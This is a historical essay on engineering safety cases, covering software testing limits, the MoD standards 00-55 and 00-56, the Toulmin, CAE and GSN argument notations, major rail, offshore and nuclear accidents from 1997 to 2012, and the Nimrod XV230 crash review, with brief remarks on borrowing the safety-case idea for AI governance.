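Suppose the software that shuts down a reactor should fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. To be 99% confident of that, testers need about 46,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure, which takes about ten and a half months at ten minutes a test. For one failure in a million, they need 4.6 million tests and nearly ninety years. If a programmer changes the code, the count should start again.

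Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, trace recognition of the limits of testing to two papers from 1993, one of them from NASA. They put the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000, before allowing for doubts about assumptions such as whether the tests resemble real use. Both men worked at Adelard, a London consultancy, and had assessed the computerised protection system for Sizewell B, Britain's pressurised-water reactor, in the 1980s.

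An engineer who needs to claim more than testing can support has to add other evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification, or records of how similar software has performed in use. These support the claim in different ways, so someone has to explain how they support it together.

The Ministry of Defence first tried to prescribe the evidence for software safety. It had found defects in software already in use and had lost many of its own scientists. In 1989 it issued a draft standard, 00-55, that centred on mathematical proof and statistical testing. Industry objected strongly, and some people tried to avoid it by classifying their systems as not safety-critical. The ministry therefore wrote a second standard, 00-56, on analysing the hazards of a whole system and classifying its parts. It published both as interim standards in April 1991.

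The final version of 00-55 followed in August 1997. According to Bloomfield and Bishop, it was the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software. Suppliers gained some freedom in how they justified their programs, but they had to write the justification down. Factory owners and oil companies already worked under a similar arrangement in goal-setting law.

### From Toulmin to CAE and GSN

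The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin had described the parts of such a justification in *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. He wanted a scheme for every kind of reasoning, including legal and scientific. Suppose someone claims that a lift is safe to use today. The grounds are that an engineer tested the cable last week. A general rule, which Toulmin called the warrant, connects the grounds to the claim. Here the rule is that a cable which passes this test will hold for at least a year. If someone doubts the warrant, the speaker can offer backing for it, such as the records of thousands of tested cables.

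Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, match Toulmin's parts of an argument to Adelard's notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). CAE's claims correspond to Toulmin's claims, its evidence to his grounds, and its arguments to his warrant and backing combined. They call his work the basis of their approach, along with their own experience of assessing systems such as Sizewell B. Yet Bloomfield and Bishop later described the approach as similar to Toulmin's but developed "somewhat independently". It may therefore have drawn less on philosophy and more on nuclear engineering than a simple line of descent from Toulmin suggests. Adelard's 1998 manual, which set out the method, also drew heavily on a British nuclear research programme.

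Researchers at the University of York developed the other main notation. In 1994 John McDermid described a software tool for building safety arguments, and Tim Kelly set out Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in his 1998 doctoral thesis. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had explained the practical motive in *Safety Case Development* (1995): safety cases were becoming larger, more complex and more expensive to produce.

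Many safety cases were hard to follow. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) describes cases with hundreds of pages of analysis and almost no explanation of how it supported the claims, so readers had to guess at the argument. Kelly reprints a passage from a real industrial case that refers the reader to two other sections within two sentences and is still unclear. He warns that a company can have a document called "Safety Case" that contains no compelling argument for safety.

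### One claim in both notations

Kelly's worked example is the control system of an industrial press, a relative of the machines that British law regulated in such detail in 1965. In GSN, the engineer builds the diagram from the top down:

1. The top box contains the main claim, or "goal": the control system's logic has no faults.
2. Two boxes below it contain "strategies", which are ways of arguing for the goal. One is to show that the system meets all its safety requirements. The other is to show that it is free of every software hazard the engineers have identified. A "context" box beside the second strategy points to the list of those hazards.
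3. The strategies lead to five smaller goals. One of them is that the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails.
4. Two "solutions", GSN's term for items of evidence, support this smaller goal. One is a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The other is the results of tests aimed at this particular hazard.

In CAE, an argument would sit between the claim about the press closing and the same two pieces of evidence. In it, the engineer might write that every combination in the fault tree includes a broken component, and that testers tried and failed to make a working press close by itself. The engineer would also state the argument's main assumption, that the analysts had thought of every combination.

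Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) use nearly identical logic, and Adelard sells a program that draws both kinds of diagram. They differ mainly in how much prose they include. A strategy in GSN is usually a short label, with assumptions and context in separate boxes. Bloomfield and Bishop prefer to write the reasoning out, because they think assumptions are often too complicated for a flow chart. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* treats claim trees, which belong to the same family as CAE diagrams, as a simplified form of GSN.

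Either diagram makes it easy to see that the fault tree and the tests both support the claim, but harder to see how much they support it together. Suppose a reviewer has 10% doubt about each. If the two could only go wrong independently, the chance that both are wrong would be 1%. But suppose both assume that the engineers understood how the press works, and there is a 5% chance that they didn't. Half of the doubt about each then comes from this shared assumption. If it is false, both fail together, so the chance that both are wrong is a little over 5%. Using more careful models, Bloomfield and Bishop also find that two lines of argument are better than one, but by less than multiplying the doubts suggests.

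The word "identified" in the second strategy is another weak point. A hazard that nobody identified has no box in the diagram, just as an accident that nobody imagined has no place on Farmer's graph. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its specification. They attribute such accidents to mistakes in deciding what the system had to do to be safe. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing. A diagram can help a reviewer ask whether the list of hazards is complete, but answering requires knowledge of aircraft, or presses.

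### A definition from a purchasing standard

Writers on AI governance often take their definition of a safety case from this engineering tradition. AISI uses the one in Defence Standard 00-56, which calls a safety case "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and it must show that the system is safe for a particular use and setting.

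The wording appears in clause 9.1 of Issue 4 (2007) of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*. But the definition almost certainly dates from Issue 3 (December 2004), since Issue 4 only clarified that issue and removed its interim status. The contents list of the 1996 issue has no clause headed "Safety Case", while Issue 3 has one, also numbered 9. Hamilton, in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, describes Issue 3 as a move away from mandatory processes and towards safety cases with explicit arguments. Bloomfield and Bishop credit the definition to the "revised" standard, and Issue 3 is the latest issue in their references. Kelly, who compared official definitions in 2003, quoted two others from the ministry but not this one.

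Cullen had reported fourteen years before the 00-56 definition, and the offshore regulations that followed his report listed what an operator had to demonstrate. The definition descends more directly from the work of Adelard, which helped to write the defence standards and drafted their requirements for safety cases. Adelard's 1998 manual called a safety case "a documented body of evidence that provides a convincing and valid argument". The 00-56 definition instead made the case an argument supported by evidence. It also dropped "adequately" before "safe", although the standard still requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable.

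Standard 00-56 governs purchases, and contractors have to follow it when their contract with the ministry requires it. The contractor produces the safety case on behalf of a "duty holder", who is responsible for the system's safety. The two can agree to change or remove requirements if this does not make the system less safe, and they settle disputes under the terms of the contract. The ministry excludes liability for any loss that results from using the standard for another purpose, which would presumably include releasing a chatbot.

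As a customer, the Ministry of Defence has real power over a manufacturer because it can reject a fighter aircraft. Unlike a regulator, however, it needs the aircraft and has usually spent a lot of money by the time the safety case arrives. Carson had worried about a similar conflict when one government department both wanted North Sea oil and policed the safety of the platforms. Defence policy on safety cases also covered the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. Outside contractors prepared the Nimrod's safety case in 2004–05, according to Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who later reviewed the loss of one of the aircraft.

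The freedom in Issue 3 also caused problems for suppliers. The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005 and expected 00-56 to guide software development from then on. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), several attempts to produce the missing guidance failed, and engineers kept downloading the obsolete standard in large numbers. The ministry eventually decided to bring it back. Like newcomers to nuclear licensing, these suppliers apparently wanted to know in advance what would count as good enough.

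### Separate histories that later met

The safety case regimes are older than the notations and did not depend on them. British nuclear inspectors were reviewing written submissions in the 1970s. HSE had accepted 225 offshore cases by the end of November 1995, when York's methods were still at an early stage and Adelard had not yet published its manual. As late as 2003, Kelly wrote that most safety cases presented their arguments in ordinary text, so the offshore regime probably used very few diagrams in its first decade.

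Kelly's list of early uses of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) includes the avionics of the Eurofighter, the Hawk jet trainer, submarine propulsion and the control systems of Rolls-Royce Trent engines. On the military projects, the main audience was the customer. Engineers also adapted the method to questions outside safety regulation, such as whether software is reliable enough, whether a computer network is secure, or whether to trust a simulation. They call the argument in these broader uses an "assurance case".

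The division was never complete. Kelly's list also includes work in industries with safety regulators, such as railway signalling, the extension of London's Jubilee line and Swedish air traffic control. In 1998 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority drafted rules under which suppliers of air traffic software would argue that they had met set goals. The notations also owed much to nuclear research, as Adelard's history shows.

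Later histories nevertheless make the two traditions look like one. Kelly opens his 2003 paper with Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988, and his 2011 slides add Windscale. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) moves from Flixborough and Piper Alpha to the spread of safety cases across industry, and then to GSN, the most commonly used notation. Each step is reasonable, since the new laws did increase demand for safety cases and therefore for ways to write them. But a reader could easily conclude that Cullen's inquiry led to the diagrams, or that the offshore industry's record supports them.

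The two traditions meet most clearly in the nuclear industry. Licence Condition 23 now requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, so a notation used in the safety case is part of a legal submission. An appendix to ONR's guide for inspectors recommends a "CAE mindset", in which the licensee decides what it is trying to show, works out which claims this depends on, and checks that the evidence for each is sufficient. One sample claim is that a reactor can safely be restarted with its graphite in its current condition and run for a stated number of years. The guide also tells inspectors to ask whether the case deals with evidence against its claims.

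ONR still lets licensees choose their own format, and it is wary of the diagrams. It reports that some companies started with a software tool for drawing the structure, and that their programmes were unproductive because they had not understood the basic ideas. It also warns that a detailed structure can give an illusion of rigour if nobody challenges it or compares it with the plant. In this regime the inspector provides the challenge. A company that draws the same diagram for its own use has to find someone else to challenge it and give that person a reason to be critical.

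The regimes and the notations therefore need separate evidence. Any fall in platform fires after 1992 could hardly be attributed to GSN. Kelly reports that companies using GSN understood their arguments better, had better discussions and agreed more quickly on how to argue for safety. Those results are useful, but they come from the notation's inventor, and quicker agreement is an improvement only if the parties agree on the right answer. A government could not use them to judge whether operators would behave more safely if the law required them to submit a case.

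To test a notation directly, researchers could give one group of reviewers a flawed argument as a diagram and another group the same argument as prose, then count the flaws each group found. ONR's policy on formats also allows a comparison within a working regime, because some licensees use CAE and others do not. Nuclear accidents are far too rare to show which format works better, but inspectors could count the serious errors they find in each kind of case. They would have to allow for the possibility that more careful companies are more likely to choose diagrams.

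## Major accidents under safety case regimes, 1997–2012

Wilkinson conceded in 2002 that safety cases could not guarantee protection from disasters. He thought accidents usually happened "because operators fail to meet the standards they set themselves" in their safety cases. He thought they were unlikely to happen because the regulator had accepted a control that could never have worked.

Official inquiries into accidents between 1997 and 2012 found four kinds of fault, which an invented gas platform can illustrate. The operator might overestimate the strength of a sealed wall when writing the safety case. The crew might prop open a door that the safety case says must stay shut. The regulator might accept a safety case that never mentions the door. Or the law might exclude some danger from the safety case, such as the gas well beneath the platform.

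### Southall and the railway's chain of approval

When the government broke up British Rail in the 1990s, it gave the track and signals to a new company, Railtrack, and the passenger trains to about 25 operating companies. The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994 required safety cases from all of them. Railtrack submitted its case to HSE, but the train operators submitted theirs to Railtrack, which decided whether to accept them.

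This made some practical sense, because Railtrack knew the network and had to fit every company's trains onto it. But Railtrack also lived on the track fees that train operators paid, so it had a commercial reason to let them run. A train operator worried about a badly placed signal had to complain to the company that owned the signal and also judged the operator's safety case. Three years earlier, on Cullen's advice, the government had moved responsibility for offshore safety out of a department that also had an interest in oil production.

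The 1994 regulations were in force on 19 September 1997, when a Great Western high-speed train to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The high-speed train carried two devices that might have prevented the crash. Staff had isolated one, which sounds a horn when the train approaches a signal that is not green, after it developed a fault. The other, Automatic Train Protection, which can apply the brakes by itself, was on trial and switched off. John Uff, the engineer and barrister who led the inquiry, found that the driver had failed to respond to two warning signals. He also blamed the company's maintenance and the lack of a Railtrack rule against running a high-speed train normally without a working horn. While the poor maintenance was a failure of practice, the missing rule was a fault in the approved arrangements, since everyone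 could have followed them and still sent out a fast train with neither device working.

### Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains commuter train left Paddington station in London, passed signal SN109 at red and collided almost head-on with a First Great Western high-speed train. The crash and the fire that followed killed 31 people, including both drivers. Turner (2024), in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years was era defining event*, reports that more than 400 people were injured.

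The government again chose Lord Cullen to lead the inquiry. His first report, published in June 2001, dealt with the crash itself. Drivers had passed signal SN109 at red eight times since August 1993. It stood on a gantry over several tracks, and the equipment for new overhead electric wires partly hid it from approaching trains. On the day of the crash, low sun was shining on the signals. Cullen concluded that the Thames driver had probably believed he had a signal to proceed. The driver had qualified 13 days before the crash, and his training had not covered SN109's history.

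Railtrack knew that history. First Great Western's safety director had written to it about signal SN109 more than a year before one of her company's trains was hit. The industry's standards, which companies had to follow under their safety cases, provided for a committee of specialists to check how well drivers could see a signal whose visibility was in doubt. Railtrack did not convene one for SN109. This fits Wilkinson's description, since a method for finding the danger existed and Railtrack didn't use it.

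*Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for trade unions, reports that Cullen saw the driver's error as a consequence of management failures. In his second report, Cullen called repeated passing of a red signal "effectively an unsafe condition" and said that failing to solve the problem amounted to accepting that condition. According to Thompsons, earlier drivers had also passed the signals at red before the crashes at Purley in 1989 and Watford in 1996, but prosecutors charged the drivers in those crashes with manslaughter. Major changes to the signals came only after the crashes.

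The lack of automatic braking is harder to fit into Wilkinson's description. Thames Trains had considered Automatic Train Protection, but a study it commissioned concluded that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit. The company had therefore applied the British test for reasonable practicability, and the result allowed it to run trains without the equipment. Its trains did have the warning horn, but the horn sounds the same for a yellow signal as for a red one, and the driver can cancel it and carry on.

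In the summer of 1999, a few weeks before the crash, ministers had already made regulations requiring railway companies to fit a train protection system by the start of 2004. Most companies complied by fitting a cheaper system that brakes a train automatically if it passes a red signal. Like the 1989 rule on offshore emergency shutdown valves, this was a specific requirement that operators could not avoid by arguing that it cost too much. The railway's safety cases had not produced the same result in the five years since 1994.

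Oversight also failed, because the Railway Inspectorate, then part of HSE, knew about SN109 but had not pressed Railtrack hard enough. Cullen's first report recorded that the inspectorate had too few staff, too little vigour and too much trust in the companies. A better-written safety case would not have fixed these problems with people and resources. Cullen had made similar criticisms of the offshore inspectors ten years before and recommended HSE as the remedy, but this time the inspectors already worked for HSE.

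### Who accepted the cases afterwards

The government changed the chain of approval without waiting for Cullen's inquiry to report. New regulations took effect on 31 December 2000 and required every train operator to submit its safety case to HSE. Railtrack kept a right to be consulted. Histories that credit this change to the inquiry are wrong about the order of events, though the crash clearly made the old arrangement hard to defend.

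Cullen's second report, on how the industry managed and regulated safety, followed on 20 September 2001. Ministers immediately accepted all 74 of its recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. Wilkinson notes that the inquiry endorsed the safety case concept. Cullen, who had earlier recommended safety cases for another industry, still wanted to keep them after they had failed to prevent a disaster in this one. He mainly proposed changing the institutions around them. Turner describes the result as a division of work between a standards body set up in 2003, an accident investigation branch set up in 2005, and the inspectorate. Previously, Railtrack had set the industry's standards and also had to work to them.

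ORR, the present rail regulator, counts 200 recommendations from the inquiries led by Cullen, including one on train protection that he led jointly with Uff. It says that the industry and government have closed or addressed them all. That is the regulator's own assessment, and "addressed" can cover a decision to do something other than what was recommended.

### Hatfield and the end of rail safety cases

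Another fatal accident happened before any of these changes took effect. On 17 October 2000 a rail broke into hundreds of pieces beneath an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. The rail had cracked from the repeated pressure of wheels. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, knew about the cracking, and a replacement rail had been lying beside the track for months, but nobody had imposed a speed limit in the meantime. Courts later fined both Balfour Beatty and Railtrack's successor, Network Rail. The main fault was in how the work was done, but the split between the companies also mattered, because Railtrack held the accepted safety case while another firm's staff inspected the rails and saw the cracks.

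Britain stopped using safety cases for its railways in 2006, when the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations implemented a 2004 European directive. The directive aimed at common requirements so that trains and companies could cross borders more easily. Network Rail now needs a safety authorisation, and each main-line train operator needs a safety certificate. To get one, a company must show that it has an adequate system for managing safety. It must still assess its risks and, under the 1974 Act, reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable, but it no longer has to submit a written argument that its whole operation is safe enough. Responsibility for enforcement also moved from HSE to the rail regulator in 2006.

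No passenger died in a train collision or derailment in Britain between February 2007 and August 2020. This is not good evidence that dropping safety cases made the railway safer, because by 2007 trains had automatic braking at the most dangerous signals, companies had retired many of the oldest and weakest carriages, and operators had spent more than a decade writing the risk assessments that their new certificates relied on. But it does show that a hazardous British industry can go for years without a disaster after it stops being required to produce safety cases. Anyone who counts the railway's improvement as evidence for safety cases has to explain why it continued after 2006.

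### Defects that operators knew about

Two later accidents, on an oil platform and at a nuclear plant, also involved warnings that the operator did not act on properly.

Shell's Brent Bravo platform, in the North Sea, stands on hollow concrete legs with pipes inside. On 11 September 2003 two men went down into one of the legs to look at a pipe that had a temporary patch over a hole. Oil and gas escaped from the pipe and killed them both. Shell pleaded guilty to safety offences, and the sheriff who held the fatal accident inquiry found that the company could have prevented the deaths. An internal Shell review had already criticised maintenance on the platform in 1999.

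HSE had accepted a safety case for Brent Bravo, as it had for every operating platform. The case is not public, so outsiders cannot check what it said about temporary repairs, but it had to show that Shell's management system would keep the platform within the law. A patch had been clamped to a pipe carrying oil and gas and left there without proper assessment, which suggests that the system was not working as described. The accident killed two people, but an explosion inside the leg could have endangered the whole crew.

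The THORP plant at Sellafield, formerly Windscale, dissolved used nuclear fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 staff discovered that about 83,000 litres of the resulting solution had leaked from a broken pipe onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. The pipe had failed from metal fatigue because the suspended tank it served could move more than the pipework could withstand.

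The plant was designed to contain and detect a leak. A steel lining would hold the liquid, and instruments and samples from the lowest part of the floor would reveal it. The lining held the liquid, so nobody was hurt and no radioactivity escaped from the building. But detection worked only in part, as HSE's investigation found that instrument readings and samples had shown signs of a leak for months before the discovery and that staff had not responded properly. British Nuclear Group, which ran the plant, admitted breaking three conditions of its site licence and paid a fine of £500,000.

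THORP was a partial success for its safety case, which provided a second barrier in case the first failed. The second barrier held. If the operator had relied on detection alone, the outcome could have been much worse. The analysis was still flawed on one point, because no one had properly revised the fatigue assessment after changes to how the tanks were held in place.

### Dangers that the analysis missed

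The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, started with a similar failure of maintenance. On the night of 10–11 December 2005 a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol. The gauge stuck, so control room staff saw a steady level while the tank kept filling. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. A separate switch should have cut off the flow when the tank was nearly full, but it didn't work because no padlock held its lever in the working position. The people who tested the switch had not been told that it needed one. More than 250,000 litres overflowed and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at about six on Sunday morning. Forty-three people were injured and nobody died. As at Flixborough, the toll would probably have been far higher on a working day.

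The operator had the safety report the law required, but did not need HSE to accept it before operating. The report and the site's procedures covered the risk of a tank overflowing, but neither the industry nor the regulators expected an explosion of this strength. According to the official investigation board, they had treated a large fire in a pool of spilled petrol as the worst realistic accident at such a depot, and planners had used the same assumption when deciding how close people could build. Investigators needed several years of research to explain why the explosion was so violent.

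Formal acceptance would probably not have corrected that mistake, because an inspector who shares an operator's assumption about the worst possible accident has no reason to reject a document based on it. Farmer's curve had the same weakness. A good inspection of the tank could still have prevented the explosion by finding the inactive switch, even if no one knew how violently a petrol cloud could explode.

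On 25 March 2012 gas began to escape on Total's Elgin platform, off the east coast of Scotland, from a well that the company had plugged the year before. All 238 people left safely, but the leak lasted more than seven weeks. A flare on the platform kept burning for several days, and only favourable conditions kept the gas away from it. The gas came from a layer of chalk above the main reservoir, which the company's engineers had wrongly believed could not produce a sustained flow. Corrosion had also weakened the well's steel lining in a way they had not foreseen. Total pleaded guilty to safety offences and paid a fine of more than £1 million in 2015.

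It is not publicly known whether the platform's safety case repeated the engineers' belief about the chalk. If it did, the case was wrong about a physical fact, and following it would not have prevented the leak. Elgin is the clearest exception to Wilkinson's rule among these accidents. It also shows the value of separate layers of protection, since the evacuation arrangements worked even though the analysis of the well had failed.

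### Montara and Longford

The blowout at Montara, in the Timor Sea off north-western Australia, started on 21 August 2009 and lasted more than ten weeks. The drilling rig's crew escaped unhurt, but oil spread over a large area and the rig later caught fire. A commission of inquiry under David Borthwick found that the cement at the bottom of the well had not sealed it. The well's owner, PTTEP Australasia, had not tested the cement properly and had installed only one of the two caps meant to serve as a second barrier.

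Australia had adopted safety cases for offshore platforms and rigs after Piper Alpha. The national safety regulator had accepted one for the rig, but it was not responsible for the condition of the well. A department of the Northern Territory government approved the plans for the well, and the commission found that it had scrutinised them far too lightly. The accepted safety case therefore covered the rig where people worked but not the well, which was the most likely source of a disaster. British regulations had covered the design and construction of wells since 1996. The Australian government later made the national regulator responsible for wells too.

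The Australian state of Victoria did not require safety cases for onshore sites at the time of the 1998 explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant, though writers sometimes list the explosion among accidents under safety case regimes. On 25 September a heat exchanger at the plant became extremely cold and broke when workers let hot oil back into it. Two men died, and most of the state lost its gas supply for about two weeks. Victoria introduced the requirement in 2000, in response to the royal commission on the explosion.

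Longford is therefore evidence about what can happen without a safety case duty. Esso had an elaborate safety management system there, but it had planned and never carried out a study of how that part of the plant might go wrong. A safety case law would have given a regulator grounds to ask for the study. Nobody can know whether a regulator would have asked, or whether the study would have identified the danger of sudden cold.

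### Comparing the accidents

| Accident | Deaths | Document in force | What failed | Where the main faults lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southall, 1997 | 7 | Safety cases of Railtrack and the train operator | Driver missed signals while both protective devices were out of use | Practice; approved rules |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | 31 | Safety cases of Railtrack and the train operators | Company left a dangerous signal uncorrected; poor driver training; no automatic braking | Practice; regulator's oversight |
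| Hatfield, 2000 | 4 | Railtrack's safety case | Companies left a cracked rail in use | Practice |
| Brent Bravo, 2003 | 2 | Offshore safety case | Temporary patch on a pipe | Practice |
| THORP, found 2005 | 0 | Nuclear safety case | Pipe broke; staff missed signs of the leak | Practice; analysis of fatigue |
| Buncefield, 2005 | 0 | Safety report, with no acceptance required | Gauge stuck and the cut-off switch was inactive | Practice; analysis of the worst accident |
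| Montara, 2009 | 0 | Safety case for the rig | Poor cement and a missing cap in the well | Outside the case's scope; another regulator's review |
| Elgin, 2012 | 0 | Offshore safety case | Gas flowed from a layer thought to be harmless | Analysis of the well |

In six of the eight accidents, people departed from standards or ignored known defects, so Wilkinson's generalisation holds up fairly well. But it is a weaker defence of safety cases than it seems, because in a safety case the company has to argue both that its precautions are suitable and that its management will keep them working. When drivers pass the same signal at red eight times in six years, or a gauge sticks 14 times in just over three months, the claim about management is false, so the safety case is also at fault.

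The tally may also mislead, because investigators work backwards from an accident, comparing what people did with what the documents told them to do, and they will nearly always find a departure. Wilkinson himself says that inspectors often found differences between a safety case and the real installation. HSE's Key Programme 3 found plant in poor condition on more than half the platforms it inspected, almost all of which never had a disaster. To learn which departures are dangerous, researchers would need to examine similar sites that had no accident, which accident inquiries do not do.

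### What follows for and against safety cases

None of these accidents shows that a safety case regime failed to reduce risk. In an invented example, an industry averages two major accidents a decade without a regime and one with it. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 86% without the regime and 63% with it. An accident is likely either way, so seeing one raises the odds that the regime is useless, rather than halving the risk, by a factor of only about 1.4. Inquiry reports cover only the accidents that happened, so they can't show how many a regime prevented.

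Three accidents in the table, Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield and Brent Bravo, disprove the stronger claim that a system is safe because a regulator has accepted its safety case. In each, people died from a danger that an accepted case was supposed to control. Buncefield is not a counterexample, because nobody had to accept the depot's report, and Montara shows only that an accepted case may not cover every danger on the site. Wilkinson never made the stronger claim and wrote that safety cases are "not a panacea".

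At Ladbroke Grove, Hatfield, Brent Bravo, THORP and Buncefield, staff or managers had evidence of trouble well before the accident. An inspector could look for such evidence without rereading the safety case's argument, by asking how often an alarm, gauge or signal has failed and what the company did each time. Responsibility was also often split between organisations. Railtrack relied on a contractor at Hatfield, two regulators divided the work at Montara, and at Buncefield the firms that supplied and fitted the switch did not make sure that the depot's staff understood it. In each case, one organisation knew an important fact and another was responsible for acting on it.

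## The Nimrod crash and the Haddon-Cave review, 2006–2009

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded. The company that studied the aircraft's hazards had not told the Ministry of Defence how many it had left unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, investigated for two years at the defence secretary's request and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

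### The fire

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. The one that exploded, XV230, had been the first to enter service, in October 1969. On 2 September 2006 it was supporting NATO and Afghan troops over Helmand Province and refuelled in mid-air.

Haddon-Cave described the crash in a 2013 speech to the offshore industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Within 90 seconds of finishing refuelling, the crew received two warnings, one of fire and one of smoke or hydraulic mist. They sent a Mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier crew saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

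Enemy forces near the crash site cut the investigation short, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's board of inquiry had to rely on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave accepted its main findings. In the Review's executive summary, which a training company reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he said there was no doubt that fuel had caught fire on a hot-air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. The duct could reach 400 degrees. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it might have leaked from a pipe coupling.

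Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended it about ten years later. In about 1989, British Aerospace installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which gave fuel a new way to reach a hot surface that had been there for twenty years. BAE Systems, the successor to both companies, later wrote most of the safety case.

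### How the safety case was produced

The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft in service, commissioned the safety case. It hired BAE Systems for the first two phases and did the third itself. QinetiQ, a privatised defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the Haddon-Cave Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

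Some later accounts give different dates. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* says the safety case took four years, following new regulations in 2002. Those regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft from September 2002, but BAE had started work more than a year earlier. In his speeches, Haddon-Cave dated the outsourcing to 2004–05, which fits only the end of the process.

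BAE had to identify and assess the hazards. It numbered the fire hazard from the duct H73. When it handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of all the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was in both groups, so the share of hazards with something unresolved was at least 40% but less than 70%.

At the handover meetings, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team and QinetiQ could have learned this from BAE's reports, but the project team did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry,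 Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team then rated the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Such a rating usually combines an accident's severity with its likelihood, so assessors can tolerate even the loss of an aircraft if they think it unlikely enough. George Baber, the team's leader, told the inquest that his team had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher, according to a press report copied into a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The press report gives the date of the grading as a meeting in August 2004, but Haddon-Cave places it after BAE's handover.

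In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The project team did not complete the safety case for another four months, and it could have looked at the duct again in that time.

Haddon-Cave told the nuclear industry that the Nimrod safety case was "entirely outsourced", but his Review shows that the ministry's project team carried out the last phase. BAE had left the rating of hazard H73 open, and the team gave it a final rating that was wrong.

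### The assumption that the aircraft was already safe

The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption fatally undermined the safety case, because people who already believed the aircraft was safe did not look hard for dangers. Preparing the safety case became a paperwork and box-ticking exercise.

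A long record without a catastrophic fire is evidence of safety, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose a fleet flies 10,000 hours a year for 30 years without such a fire (the numbers are invented). If the true rate were one fire in 100,000 hours, the chance of that record would be about 5%. The record therefore gives good reason to reject any higher rate, but even at one fire in 100,000 hours the fleet would lose an aircraft every ten years on average.

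The Nimrod had also changed between 1969, when it entered service, and 2001. Only flights after about 1989 tested the permanent refuelling equipment together with the hot duct. In the invented fleet, only twelve of the thirty years would therefore count, and the record would be compatible with a rate of one fire every four years. The RAF also used the real Nimrods more heavily in the late 1990s and early 2000s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the quieter years were a poor guide to the risk.

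Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing much alarm. Haddon-Cave called this "the normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a recurring fault because it has caused nothing terrible. Managers did not track trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures.

In 1998 an RAF review team had warned of low staffing, declining experience and growing demands on an old aircraft. Notes of a meeting about its report dismissed the concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, Haddon-Cave describes how the ministry's logistics organisation then had to cut costs by 20% in five years while reorganising repeatedly and supporting two wars. Delays to a replacement aircraft also kept the old Nimrods flying longer than planned. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have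 been out of service by September 2006.

### Responsibility and responses

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: three at BAE, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ, and two senior officers who had run the logistics organisation. He considered BAE's conduct serious enough to raise questions about its ethical culture. The project team had given the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ had never clarified its role.

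BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings and apologised "unreservedly". It said it had already learned from mistakes in the safety review that began in 2001 and had made improvements. Baber accepted at the inquest that the grading was wrong, and said nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known what was learned later. He told Haddon-Cave he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of airworthiness supervision above him. Haddon-Cave thought the cuts and reorganisation partly explained but did not excuse the personal failures of Baber and a colleague.

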